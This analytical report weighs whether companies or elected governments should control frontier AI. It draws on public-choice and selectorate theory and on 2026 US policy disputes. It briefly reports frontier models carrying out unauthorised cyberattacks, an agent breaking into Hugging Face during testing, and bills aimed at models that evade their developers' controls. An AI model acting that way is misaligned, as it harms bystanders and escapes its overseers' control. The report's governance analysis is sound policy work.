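# Companies or Elected Government as Stewards of Powerful AI: Narrow Interests and the Public-Choice Argument

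## The question and the terms it needs

Who should control the most capable artificial intelligence is a question in AI governance, a field that studies the rules and institutions around AI and draws much of its theory from economics and political science. The usual candidates are the companies that build these systems and the elected governments of the countries where those companies work. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman asked for a public debate on whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI, according to *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist.

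In 2026 the question became practical in the United States. A handful of companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. When President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with industry leaders in September, six chief executives represented the field, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks outside the laboratory, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Public ownership has also drawn support from both sides of US politics. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, days after Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, had proposed taking half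 of the companies' stock. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

Some people hold that elected government is the safer steward of AI because the public can vote out a government but not a company. Others hold that government is no safer, or worse. They draw on public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives as buyers and sellers do. A third group wants control divided so that no company or government office can decide everything alone. Two titles from 2026 show how far apart the first two groups are: Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) and R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

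### Three questions in one

A fair comparison sets real companies against real governments, but it is easy to examine only the companies' faults. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said in December that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to legislate, AP reports. She may be right about him, but the claim that Congress, or the agencies it empowers, would do better needs its own evidence.

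Critics of public shareholding can also compare an actual government with an ideal one. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank, objects that a government with shares in companies it also regulates is a referee with a stake in the teams. That is a real defect of public shareholding. But DeHaven's standard is a government that acts as a neutral regulator and customer, and how close any actual government has come to that is open to dispute.

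Even when comparing real institutions, people who ask which steward is safer may be asking different things. The question could be about motives, meaning whether one steward wants something that benefits fewer people than what the other wants. It could be about decisions, meaning whether a steward's choices favour a few at everyone else's expense, whatever its motives. Or it could be about correction, meaning who can reverse a choice that turns out badly, and how soon.

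The three questions can have different answers. A company that cares only for profit may still sell a useful model cheaply to hundreds of millions of people, because a rival will if it does not. A politician who cares only for re-election may pass a good safety law because voters want one. A conscientious official who hears mostly from one industry may write rules that suit that industry. Proving that officials are as selfish as executives would therefore answer the question about motives but not the other two. Likewise, a founder's public spirit does not guarantee good decisions, and is even less of a guarantee that bad ones can be undone.

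Companies and elected governments can be corrected at different speeds. Voters gave Democrats both houses of Congress in November 2026, but the new majorities don't take their seats until January, and the president whose agencies review frontier models stays in office until January 2029. A government can also reverse itself much faster. US export controls halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A dissatisfied customer can leave a company the same day, but this does little for a bystander harmed by the company's product.

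Secrecy slows the correction of mistakes whether companies or government are in charge. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, so outsiders were unsure even which models it covered. Inside the companies, the difficulty is partly technical. Nat Purser, of an institute that campaigns for mandatory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do.

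### Stewards, interests and agents

In this report, a steward is whoever has the final say over building, releasing and using a powerful AI system. That authority can be split between parties. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, The Strategist paraphrased the Pentagon's position as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it". Under that arrangement, Anthropic would be the steward for building the models and the Pentagon for using them.

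A narrow interest is the interest of a small group, pursued in a way that makes everyone else lose more in total than the group gains. Suppose a decision brings 1,000 people $1 million each and costs 300 million people $10 each. The winners gain $1 billion and the losers lose $3 billion, so the decision serves a narrow interest. If the cost were $2 each, the losses would total $600 million and the interest would no longer be narrow in this sense, although one might still object to the distribution. The 1,000 people gain the same amount in both cases, so profit alone does not make an interest narrow.

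Much of the harm AI could do is uncertain, which makes it harder to weigh against the gain. If an early release earns a company's owners $1 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of damage to others, the expected loss is $5 billion and the release is narrow. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent would calculate an expected loss of $500 million and conclude that the release is not narrow. A lot of the disagreement over whether companies behave narrowly is about that probability. The same comparison applies to governments. An official who blocks a useful model to protect a favoured rival also serves a few people at the expense of many.

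An agent is someone who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to serve the principal's aims when the principal cannot fully watch what the agent does.

- **Company leaders** answer to a board of directors, and through it to shareholders. Customers can take their money elsewhere but cannot dismiss anyone.
- **Elected politicians** answer to voters, at fixed dates and on every issue at once.
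- **Career officials** keep their posts when governments change, and they answer to the public only through the politicians above them.

The phrase "elected government" leaves out the career officials who do a good part of the work. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies including the Treasury, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to run a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The same agencies set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. A voter who thinks the threshold is too high cannot see the test or vote on the threshold. The voter can only choose a president, who appoints the agency heads, who direct the staff.

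Companies and governments therefore tend to fail in different ways. Even a chief executive who serves the shareholders perfectly is serving a small group. In government the principal is the whole electorate, but voters control the person who decides only weakly and through many intermediaries. Much of the argument over stewardship is about whether it is worse to have an agent who reliably serves a small group or one who is supposed to serve everyone but may not.

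The chains also cross when an elected politician weighs in on a decision that formally belongs to the board, as the shareholders' agent. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and the company reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board directly.

### From self-regulation to full ownership

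Governments have several options between leaving companies alone and taking them over. Hard nationalisation is government ownership of a company. Soft nationalisation is control through equity stakes, contracts, vetoes or pre-release review, while the company stays in private hands. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also counts subsidies, export controls and the allocation of computing power, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. Such a wide definition makes the word less informative, since governments subsidise and inspect many industries that nobody calls nationalised. A stricter test is whether the government has gained the final say over building, releasing or using a system.

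| Form | How it works | Who holds the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company writes and applies its own safety rules, within the general law | Company leaders |
| Licensing | The company may not build or release a model until a regulator permits it | The regulator: career officials under political appointees, with appeal to the courts |
| Veto on release | The company may release a model unless the government objects | Company leaders by default; the holder of the veto when it objects |
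| Minority equity without votes | The government owns some shares and collects the returns | Company leaders |
| Equity with blocking rights | The government holds half the votes, or a special share with a veto over listed decisions | Neither side alone, on the matters covered |
| Full ownership | The government owns the company and appoints its managers | Elected politicians, through appointees and career officials |

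On paper, the United States in late 2026 belongs in the top row. The September accord relies on internal and external auditors and is not binding, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Under the June order, the government asks developers to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release but does not require it. Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. According to an analysis at Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress.

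The voluntary scheme works differently in practice. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats this and the government's withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's Fable model as confirmation that the voluntary scheme is an involuntary licensing regime. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Even "licensing" may be too generous a term, because licence applicants normally know the criteria and this framework remains unpublished. It resembles an informal veto held by whoever in the administration makes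 the decision.

Several bills would write a veto into law, and they differ most in who would hold it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which Commerce could only request a suspension and a federal judge in Washington would decide. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* says there would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a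 model that evades its developer's controls. The draft would bar every other agency and officer from suspending a model.

One bill gives the final say to a member of the president's cabinet, and the other to an unelected judge whom no president can dismiss. Anthropic would be subject to its own bill, and a high bar suits a company that wants few interruptions. But the same bar would restrain an administration that wanted to punish one developer or favour another, so the bill can't be judged by its origin alone.

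A veto can also fail if it applies at the wrong stage. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Under the bill, OpenAI would therefore have remained steward during the building stage.

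The size of an equity stake is a poor guide to who controls a company's decisions. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that Altman has floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving US sovereign funds 5 per cent of their equity. A stake of that size could not outvote the other shareholders, and Kalash would have governments cap or suspend their votes in any case. Sanders wants the government to hold half the stock, with voting shares and equal board representation, so that it can "block decisions that hurt our citizens", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). With votes and seats split evenly, neither side could act without the other. CBS News reports that the government can veto some corporate decisions at US Steel through a single "golden share".

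A government can also influence a company without owning shares in it. Trump called for the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel to resign days before announcing the government's stake of roughly 10 per cent in the company.

Full government ownership would settle who has the legal authority to decide, but it would still be unclear who decides in practice. The president, an appointed director and the technical staff who understood the system would share the final say, and the president is the only one of them the public elects.

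## The case for elected government as the safer steward

Supporters of government stewardship can concede that voters would choose only one of the officials who share the final say, but they reply that voters choose no one in a company. Their case begins with what leaders could lose when a decision harms other people.

### Who pays for a bad decision

A chief executive who loses shareholders' money may be fired. Harm to anyone else matters to the company only if it costs the company money, for example through a legal penalty, a court award, or customers who hear of the harm and leave.

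Courts cannot make shareholders lose more than their shares are worth. In the earlier example, a release had a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of damage, or $5 billion on average. If the company is worth $100 billion, its owners' expected loss is only 1 per cent of that, or $1 billion, even if the courts work perfectly and take everything the company has. The owners would therefore gain on average from a release that earns them $2 billion, even though it would leave everybody else worse off. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the possible damage grows relative to the company's value.

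Reputation can deter only harms that people find out about. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, gives an example from British Columbia. OpenAI had information for the police but alerted them only after meeting with the provincial government. According to the essay, the public would not have known about this without the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

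Founders can still try to build a company that cares about outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with people who feared what ordinary corporate AI development would do. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that market incentives then co-opted both companies. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal had already described the mechanism in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). Developers have to make decisions, such as how to source and filter training data, where the public interest will predictably conflict with returns on investment. Once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, Lazar and Pascal expect financial interests to determine the company's priorities, whatever its corporate structure. That is plausible, but outsiders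 can't easily tell whether investors have captured a company's mission or the mission simply needs a lot of capital.

Elected officials answer to people a company can ignore. Nearly every adult citizen has one vote, so someone harmed by a policy counts for as much at the polls as someone who profits from it. In a company, votes usually come with shares, so people who own no shares usually have no vote. Between elections, courts can strike down an unlawful order, and a legislature can summon officials and cut their budgets. The US Freedom of Information Act lets a journalist request a federal agency's records, whereas no general law gives outsiders a similar right to a company's internal documents. Companies face courts and reporters too, so the difference is one of degree, and it shrinks further when officials work in secret. The Act exempts classified material, and the cyber test that Trump's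 June order set up is classified.

### A model of leaders who want to keep their jobs

A well-known model in political science supports the accountability argument without assuming that politicians are public-spirited. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents the model, which starts from two groups. The selectorate, of size S, consists of everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

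Suppose a leader has a budget R, needs the support of a coalition of W members, and wants only to stay in office. The leader can buy that support with private payments, which go only to coalition members. No leader can pay each member more than R/W, which would take the whole budget.

The leader can instead provide a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they support the leader. If the good costs p and is worth v to each resident, each of the W coalition members gives up p/W in payments and gains v. A member therefore prefers the public good when v is greater than p/W, or equivalently when W is greater than p/v. This calculation leaves out the benefit to people outside the coalition, who receive the good only because the leader cannot supply it to the coalition without supplying it to them.

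For example, a country has 100 million residents and its leader has a budget of $1 billion. A public good would use the whole budget and be worth $500 to each resident, or $50 billion in all.

- **With a W of 10**, the leader can pay each supporter $100 million. No supporter would swap that for a benefit worth $500, so the leader makes the payments and the country goes without $50 billion of benefits.
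- **With a W of 10 million**, the same budget comes to $100 per supporter. The public good is worth five times as much to each of them. To match it in cash the leader would need $5 billion, so the public good is by far the cheaper way to keep support.

The switch comes when W is 2 million, where the payment and the public good are both worth $500, and it involves no change in the leader's motives.

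The size of the selectorate also matters because it affects loyalty. A challenger can promise supporters the entire budget today but cannot guarantee them a place in the coalition later. If the new leader picks a coalition from the whole selectorate, each person's chance of a place is W/S. With 10 places and a selectorate of 10 million, the chance is one in a million, so current supporters have a strong reason to stay loyal, and the leader can pay them much less than R/W and keep the difference. With 10 million places and a selectorate of 20 million, the chance is one in two, and the leader has to spend more to keep supporters loyal.

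Two of the model's creators, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, later applied it to companies in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud* (2004). There, the winning coalition consists of insiders such as board members and senior managers. A board often has about ten members, so a company is near the small end of the example. The private goods are the benefits that insiders receive. The "public goods" are dividends and a rising share price, which reach every shareholder in proportion to their shares, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledge that these are not public goods in the full sense. The model does not include people who own no shares, so even if a company enlarged its winning coalition tenfold, its leaders would still have no reason, within the model, to spend anything on them.

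Shareholders do not have firm control over chief executives either, but that does not make executives answerable to the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite an estimate that even among the worst-performing tenth of companies by stock return, only 6.1 per cent replaced their chief executive.

Their own data complicate the case for large coalitions. They compared 372 randomly chosen US companies with 91 that faced allegations of accounting fraud, and found that managers who depended on a larger coalition were more likely to misreport results. Their explanation is that these managers can more easily lose their jobs over poor performance, so they have more reason to hide it. If the same holds in politics, an elected steward would have strong reasons both to supply public goods and to conceal an AI accident before an election.

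Applying the model to companies also leaves out customers. A ruler in the model starts with a budget, but a company has to earn one from buyers who can go elsewhere. Bystanders do not have that leverage, so the model's pessimistic conclusions about companies fit harm to third parties much better than prices or product quality.

The theory also has a weakness on the government side. The political scientists Arena and Nicoletti argue that its core assumptions do not clearly predict public goods in more inclusive systems. Leaders there may instead supply club goods, which benefit one group and exclude the rest. In the example, suppose $1 billion could also buy something worth $600 to each of the leader's 10 million supporters and nothing to anyone else. Supporters prefer it to the public good worth $500 to each resident, so the leader chooses $6 billion of benefits over $50 billion. A subsidy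 for industries in a few closely fought states would work similarly. A large W therefore rules out spending the whole budget to enrich ten people, but it does not guarantee that the other 90 million residents get anything.

### Tests of the model

The model's creators tested it at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), mainly by comparing countries. They reported that countries with larger coalitions had longer life expectancy, higher literacy and more political freedom. But they derived W, their measure of coalition size, from standard measures of democracy, and it was highly correlated with them. They therefore had to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of democracies' other features.

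Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the analysis in *The Logic of Political Survival* had failed to separate the effect of W from that of democracy. The analysis controlled only for the part of each country's democracy score that W and S could not predict, rather than for the score itself. It therefore attributed everything that W and democracy had in common to W. Clarke and Stone proved that, for the estimate on W, this is equivalent to leaving democracy out altogether.

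Clarke and Stone reran the analysis with the actual measures of democracy and national income. For government spending, the coefficient on coalition size (W) went from 2.32 to minus 4.47, meaning that larger coalitions were now associated with lower spending. Of the 70 coefficients in the book's two central empirical chapters, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant with the opposite sign. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The book had credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest, an estimate Clarke and Stone judged more than four times too large. They acknowledged that the theory might still be right and the data at fault, since the measure of W took only five values. But when they used a measure they considered better, 2 results supported the theory, 10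 went against it and 17 were not significant.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests without that method, controlling for elements of democracy other than coalition size (W). Coalition size had the predicted effect, with statistical significance, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. These results support the theory much more strongly than Clarke and Stone's, but they depend a good deal on which elements of democracy are treated as separate from coalition size.

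The dispute matters for stewardship of AI mostly because it affects whether findings about countries apply to companies. Clarke and Stone credit democracy with the effects that the book had credited to coalition size, which is no argument against elected government. If coalition size produces these effects, one can count a company's winning coalition and predict how its leaders will behave. But if the effects come from something else about democracies, perhaps a free press or the habits of their citizens, the comparison of countries has no bearing on companies. Neither side compared a government with a firm. The model is best taken as a good reason to expect selfish leaders to behave differently in different institutions, with some contested support from data on countries.

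### Private control of general AI

The argument becomes starker if AI becomes a source of political power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a typical person. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what follows if the first organisation to build AGI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else.

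He argues that whoever builds the system has to decide which principles it will follow, who may change them, and who settles doubtful cases. By default that authority belongs to the project's governing board. Suppose the system then speeds up AI research until it produces something far more capable than people, before anyone else catches up. Control of the project could then amount to control of armies, industry and rival AI programmes, and one organisation's rules would become something like a constitution for the world.

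MacAskill expects an AGI built by a private company to obey either the chief executive or the company's governance structure. If it obeys the chief executive, he thinks autocracy is likely. If it obeys the governance structure, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once the AGI exists. Otherwise, power rests with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. He points out that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to restrain political power, while democracy is the best approach people have tried. He also expects a government to intervene eventually if a company gets close to AGI, and would prefer it to be prepared.

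MacAskill has doubts about governments, however. A company operates under a state that starts out with far more force and can monitor and seize the company, so he rates a private company as the least likely kind of project to become a world government. A project run by a single state has no such authority above it. Other countries could threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make chips, but these are dangerous ways to restrain a state. Moving AGI from a company to its national government therefore replaces a badly designed internal check with a better one but removes an external check.

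He prefers a coalition of democratic countries, so that if one government turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Members would have fixed, weighted votes under an interim agreement that they would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. He argues that going from one person in charge to 100 million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. This arithmetic counts how many people a system represents but not how well it represents them, and the club-goods problem concerns how well.

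Forethought published the piece as work in progress, and MacAskill calls its conclusions weakly held. He claims only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable than they would otherwise be, not that they are best overall. The argument gives considerable support for preferring a group of democracies to a company, but less for preferring a single administration to a company, particularly if AI could also weaken the elections that restrain that administration.

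### The calls for nationalisation

Unlike MacAskill, some writers in 2026 proposed seizing AI companies. The most drastic was the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the government should take the companies and pay their owners nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. He calls it a "sovereignty question" because, as he sees it, a few tech oligarchs control something they themselves describe as catastrophically dangerous, and the public cannot see inside the laboratories. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to inflate share prices, and Ackerman thinks either possibility is a reason not to leave the companies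 in charge.

The plan has obvious difficulties. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Ackerman objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, yet a defence law would place it under the president and the defence agencies. His complaint that outsiders cannot see what the industry is doing would apply equally to a classified government laboratory.

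Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a more measured case in an article in May. They asked whether the state should nationalise AI or at least hold a substantial part of its equity. In *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS podcast about the reaction to the article, Baig lists their grounds as public safety, strategic importance, distributional fairness and "common imperative".

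*Who should own AI?*, a July reply to Baig and Annett in The Business Times, sets out their reasoning before rejecting most of it. Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can power cities or destroy them. They add that a handful of firms may soon run the systems on which whole economies depend, and that economic power on this scale turns into political power. They also argue that the public deserves a share of the returns, because public money paid for much of the underlying research and the public generated the training data.

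The main objection in The Business Times is that a state can restrict access to uranium but not to code and know-how that have already spread around the world. The reply also predicts that nationalised laboratories would be slower and less capable, though possibly safer, but it concedes that the case for nationalisation is strongest for frontier models. The strength of that case depends on how long a frontier model stays ahead. Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading laboratories. If they are right, a government that took over those laboratories would have sole control of any given capability for months. That may be long enough to fix some weaknesses, but it is far less control than states have over nuclear fuel. This does not affect the fairness argument, but that argument is about income, and a government could collect the public's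 share through taxes or non-voting stock while leaving the final say with the companies.

Schneier and Sanders propose that if investors decide OpenAI and Anthropic will never earn an adequate return, the United States should take the companies over instead of letting them collapse. Bodies resembling the national laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight, and local or regional public utilities would run the computing, with strict rules on what they charge. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories. Without such a collapse, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, Schneier and Sanders favour the kind of intervention that governments use with airlines and drug companies. Much of their case for public ownership rests on what an agency could do, such as refusing advertisers' money or training only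 on properly licensed data. But they are comparing existing companies with an agency that has yet to be set up, and that agency could do none of these things.

The concern in the essay on Canada is the reverse, government influence over companies. Its case for a nationalised Canadian AI rests partly on US companies being subject to US law and "increasingly bowing to" President Trump. That influence looks like democratic control to an American voter, but Canadians can't vote for the government that exercises it.

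### Less partial, or more legitimate

Advocates of government stewardship often conflate two claims. The first is that elected government is less partial, meaning its decisions favour a few people less often. The second is that it is more legitimate, meaning it has a better right to decide, even when it decides badly. The selectorate model concerns partiality, while Lazar and Pascal mainly address legitimacy.

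Evidence that politicians favour their friends weakens the claim that elected government is less partial than a company, but leaves the claim that it is more legitimate largely intact. A company's leaders might impartially choose the safety policy that an ideally informed public would have chosen, but nobody affected by it authorised them to decide. Suppose a president, acting under a statute, then relaxes the same policy to please an industry in a state he needs to win. His decision is partial, but voters gave him the power to make it and can elect someone who will reverse it.

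Lazar and Pascal call the private pursuit of AGI "self-evidently undemocratic". In a democracy the people are sovereign, and a board of directors cannot adequately represent everyone whose life AGI would change. They also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. A company that consults the public still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. By that standard, a small public shareholding would achieve little. Kalash recommends a "transparent, non-controlling claim" on AI companies partly because it would help them through a crisis of legitimacy. Such a claim might well make the companies more popular, but it would give citizens some of the income without any say in what the companies build.

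A defender of the companies could answer that democracies let private firms develop most new technology without a vote, and that a legislature which declines to stop them has in effect consented. Lazar and Pascal regard this as a choice made by default, and think AGI is too consequential to be decided that way. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. A legislature's silence is closer to consent when it follows a long debate than when the legislature never considered the question.

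Legitimacy also has limits as an argument for government. It covers only people with a vote, which leaves out Canadians and everyone else abroad. It also depends on officials using powers that the law gives them. This gives some force to the Pentagon's insistence that elected government, not Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. Informal pressure on OpenAI to restrict a release, under unpublished criteria, has a weaker claim to democratic authority. A legitimate government can still cause a catastrophe, so legitimacy by itself makes government safer only to the extent that people can remove it.

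Legitimacy also does not require state ownership. Lazar and Pascal want society to decide democratically whether to build AGI at all, and a statute requiring developers to obtain a public licence would give that decision to elected government. They also call for deep democratic oversight of private developers and a well-funded public alternative to them.

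## The public-choice argument: officials have interests of their own

The licensing office, the oversight committees and the public laboratory that Lazar and Pascal want would all be staffed by people with careers, budgets and elections to think about. Public choice theory starts from the interests of such people. The mostly American economists who developed it from the late 1950s concluded that a democratic government can serve a few people at everyone else's expense even if nobody in it is unusually wicked.

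### The same person in the shop and the polling booth

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made explicit the central assumption that people have the same motives in politics as in markets. This assumption is called behavioural symmetry. They saw no reason to think that a person who shops, works and invests has different motives when she votes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Buchanan, James M. (1919-2013)*, they wanted to replace a romantic view of politics with a realistic one. They rejected the belief that moving an activity from private hands to the state replaces the motive of private gain with a concern for the social good.

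The symmetry assumption is milder than many of its users and critics suppose. Buchanan and Tullock expected narrow self-interest to count for more in markets than in politics, and they said their theory would explain only part of what governments do. In his 1986 Nobel lecture (excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017), Buchanan described economic interest as one of the "goods" that people value in both markets and politics. The assumption therefore allows for senators to be public-spirited, provided it allows the same for chief executives.

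Buchanan and Tullock also distinguished a broad version of their theory from a narrow one. In the broad version, people use politics to get whatever they want, which could include clean air for strangers. That is true of nearly everyone and predicts very little. In the narrow version, people on average choose more wealth for themselves over less, which leads to predictions that could prove false. The claim that officials pursue their own interests counts against government stewardship of AI only if those interests are narrow.

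They defended the narrow version partly on moral grounds, arguing that self-restraint takes effort and is always scarce, so a society should prefer institutions that need less of it. They also argued on empirical grounds that the assumption is worth keeping if it helps explain what governments do.

### Why voters stay ignorant

Economists of the 1950s often told governments what they should do without asking why the people in charge would do it. Downs (1957) tried to answer that question in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. A coal miner's social function is to supply coal, but he does it for the wages, and Downs assumed that governing works the same way. In his model, a party is a team of people who want office for the income, prestige and power. They adopt policies to win elections, and any good they do for the public is a by-product.

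This need not harm the public. Downs argued that if everyone had perfect knowledge, the governing party would weigh every citizen's preferences equally, because each has one vote and a party gains nothing by trading one person's vote for another's.

Real voters have to spend time finding out what a government has done and what its rivals would do. The reward for voting correctly is tiny, because one vote almost never changes the result. Most people therefore do best to rely on information that reaches them without effort, such as what they hear from colleagues or on the car radio. Economists call this rational ignorance. Downs allowed for exceptions, including people who enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or the government. He also noted that a well-informed electorate would benefit almost everyone, but each person would get that benefit whether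 or not she was well informed herself.

Money has political value because voters are poorly informed. A biased selection of true facts can sway uncertain voters, and putting those facts in front of them costs money. Parties need money for this purpose and can raise it by selling policy favours. Downs regarded this trade as rational for both sides, but it gives citizens unequal influence even though their votes count equally.

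### Four firms against 260 million adults

Mancur Olson explained which groups are likely to buy those favours. People with a common interest may not act together to promote it, because everyone in the group enjoys the result whether or not they helped to bring it about (Olson 2008, *collective action*). Before Olson's work in the 1960s, social scientists often assumed that such people would act together.

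Suppose a rule would give four firms $500 million each and cost 260 million adults $10 each. The firms would gain $2 billion and the public would lose $2.6 billion. Society would be $600 million worse off, so the rule serves a narrow interest.

Now suppose that a successful campaign for the rule costs $100 million. Any one of the firms could pay for the whole campaign and still gain $400 million. If a successful campaign against the rule costs the same, each adult would need to pay only about 38 cents to save $10. But each adult knows that her 38 cents won't decide whether the campaign succeeds. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays and the rule passes.

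Larger groups are harder to organise because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit. If an industry has two identical firms, each receives half the benefit of anything it does for the industry, and the two can bargain over who pays. In a group of a million, each member receives a millionth. Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment, and some American farm organisations deduct their dues from the rebates farmers receive from cooperatives. Established and well-paid groups usually find such incentives more easily than poor ones, and Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

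This argument applies to companies as well as governments. If the four firms formed a cartel and took $10 from each adult in higher prices, or saved money by leaving a hazard in place, the same 260 million people would find it just as hard to organise against them. Olson describes his theory as a general statement of the logic of market failure. Besides explaining why governments favour small groups, it explains why large groups need governments, since taxes are the usual way for a large group to pay for something that benefits everyone.

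### What a vote is worth

Voters could stop the rule without a campaign if enough of them voted against the politicians who support it. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out a condition for when it makes sense to vote:

pB + D > C

- p is the probability that one person's vote decides the election.
- B is the benefit to her if her side wins instead of losing.
- D is whatever she gets from voting regardless of the result, such as the satisfaction of doing her duty.
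- C is the cost of voting, mostly her time.

Suppose the election will decide only whether the rule passes, and p is one in ten million. A selfish voter has $10 at stake, so pB is a millionth of a dollar. If voting takes an hour that she values at $20, she will vote only if D covers nearly all of the $20.

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that many people vote to benefit others as well as themselves, which makes a large difference to whether voting is worth the effort.

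| What the voter counts | B | pB |
|---|---|---|
| Her own loss | $10 | $0.000001 |
| Every adult's loss | $2.6 billion | $260 |
| Every adult's loss minus the firms' gains | $600 million | $60 |
| The same net loss, at a tenth of its value | $60 million | $6 |

A voter who counts everyone's loss has an expected gain of $260, far more than the cost of an hour. If she also counts the firms' gains, the figure is still $60. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to be decisive, but the outcome affects more people. These effects roughly cancel, so pB approaches a constant instead of zero, as Gelman explained in Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008).

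A selfish voter and a public-spirited voter have the same odds of deciding an election under the same rule. Whether it is irrational to vote on the issues therefore depends on what voters care about, as well as on the size of the electorate. Public-choice theorists who treat voters' selfishness as a harmless simplification have assumed much of their conclusion.

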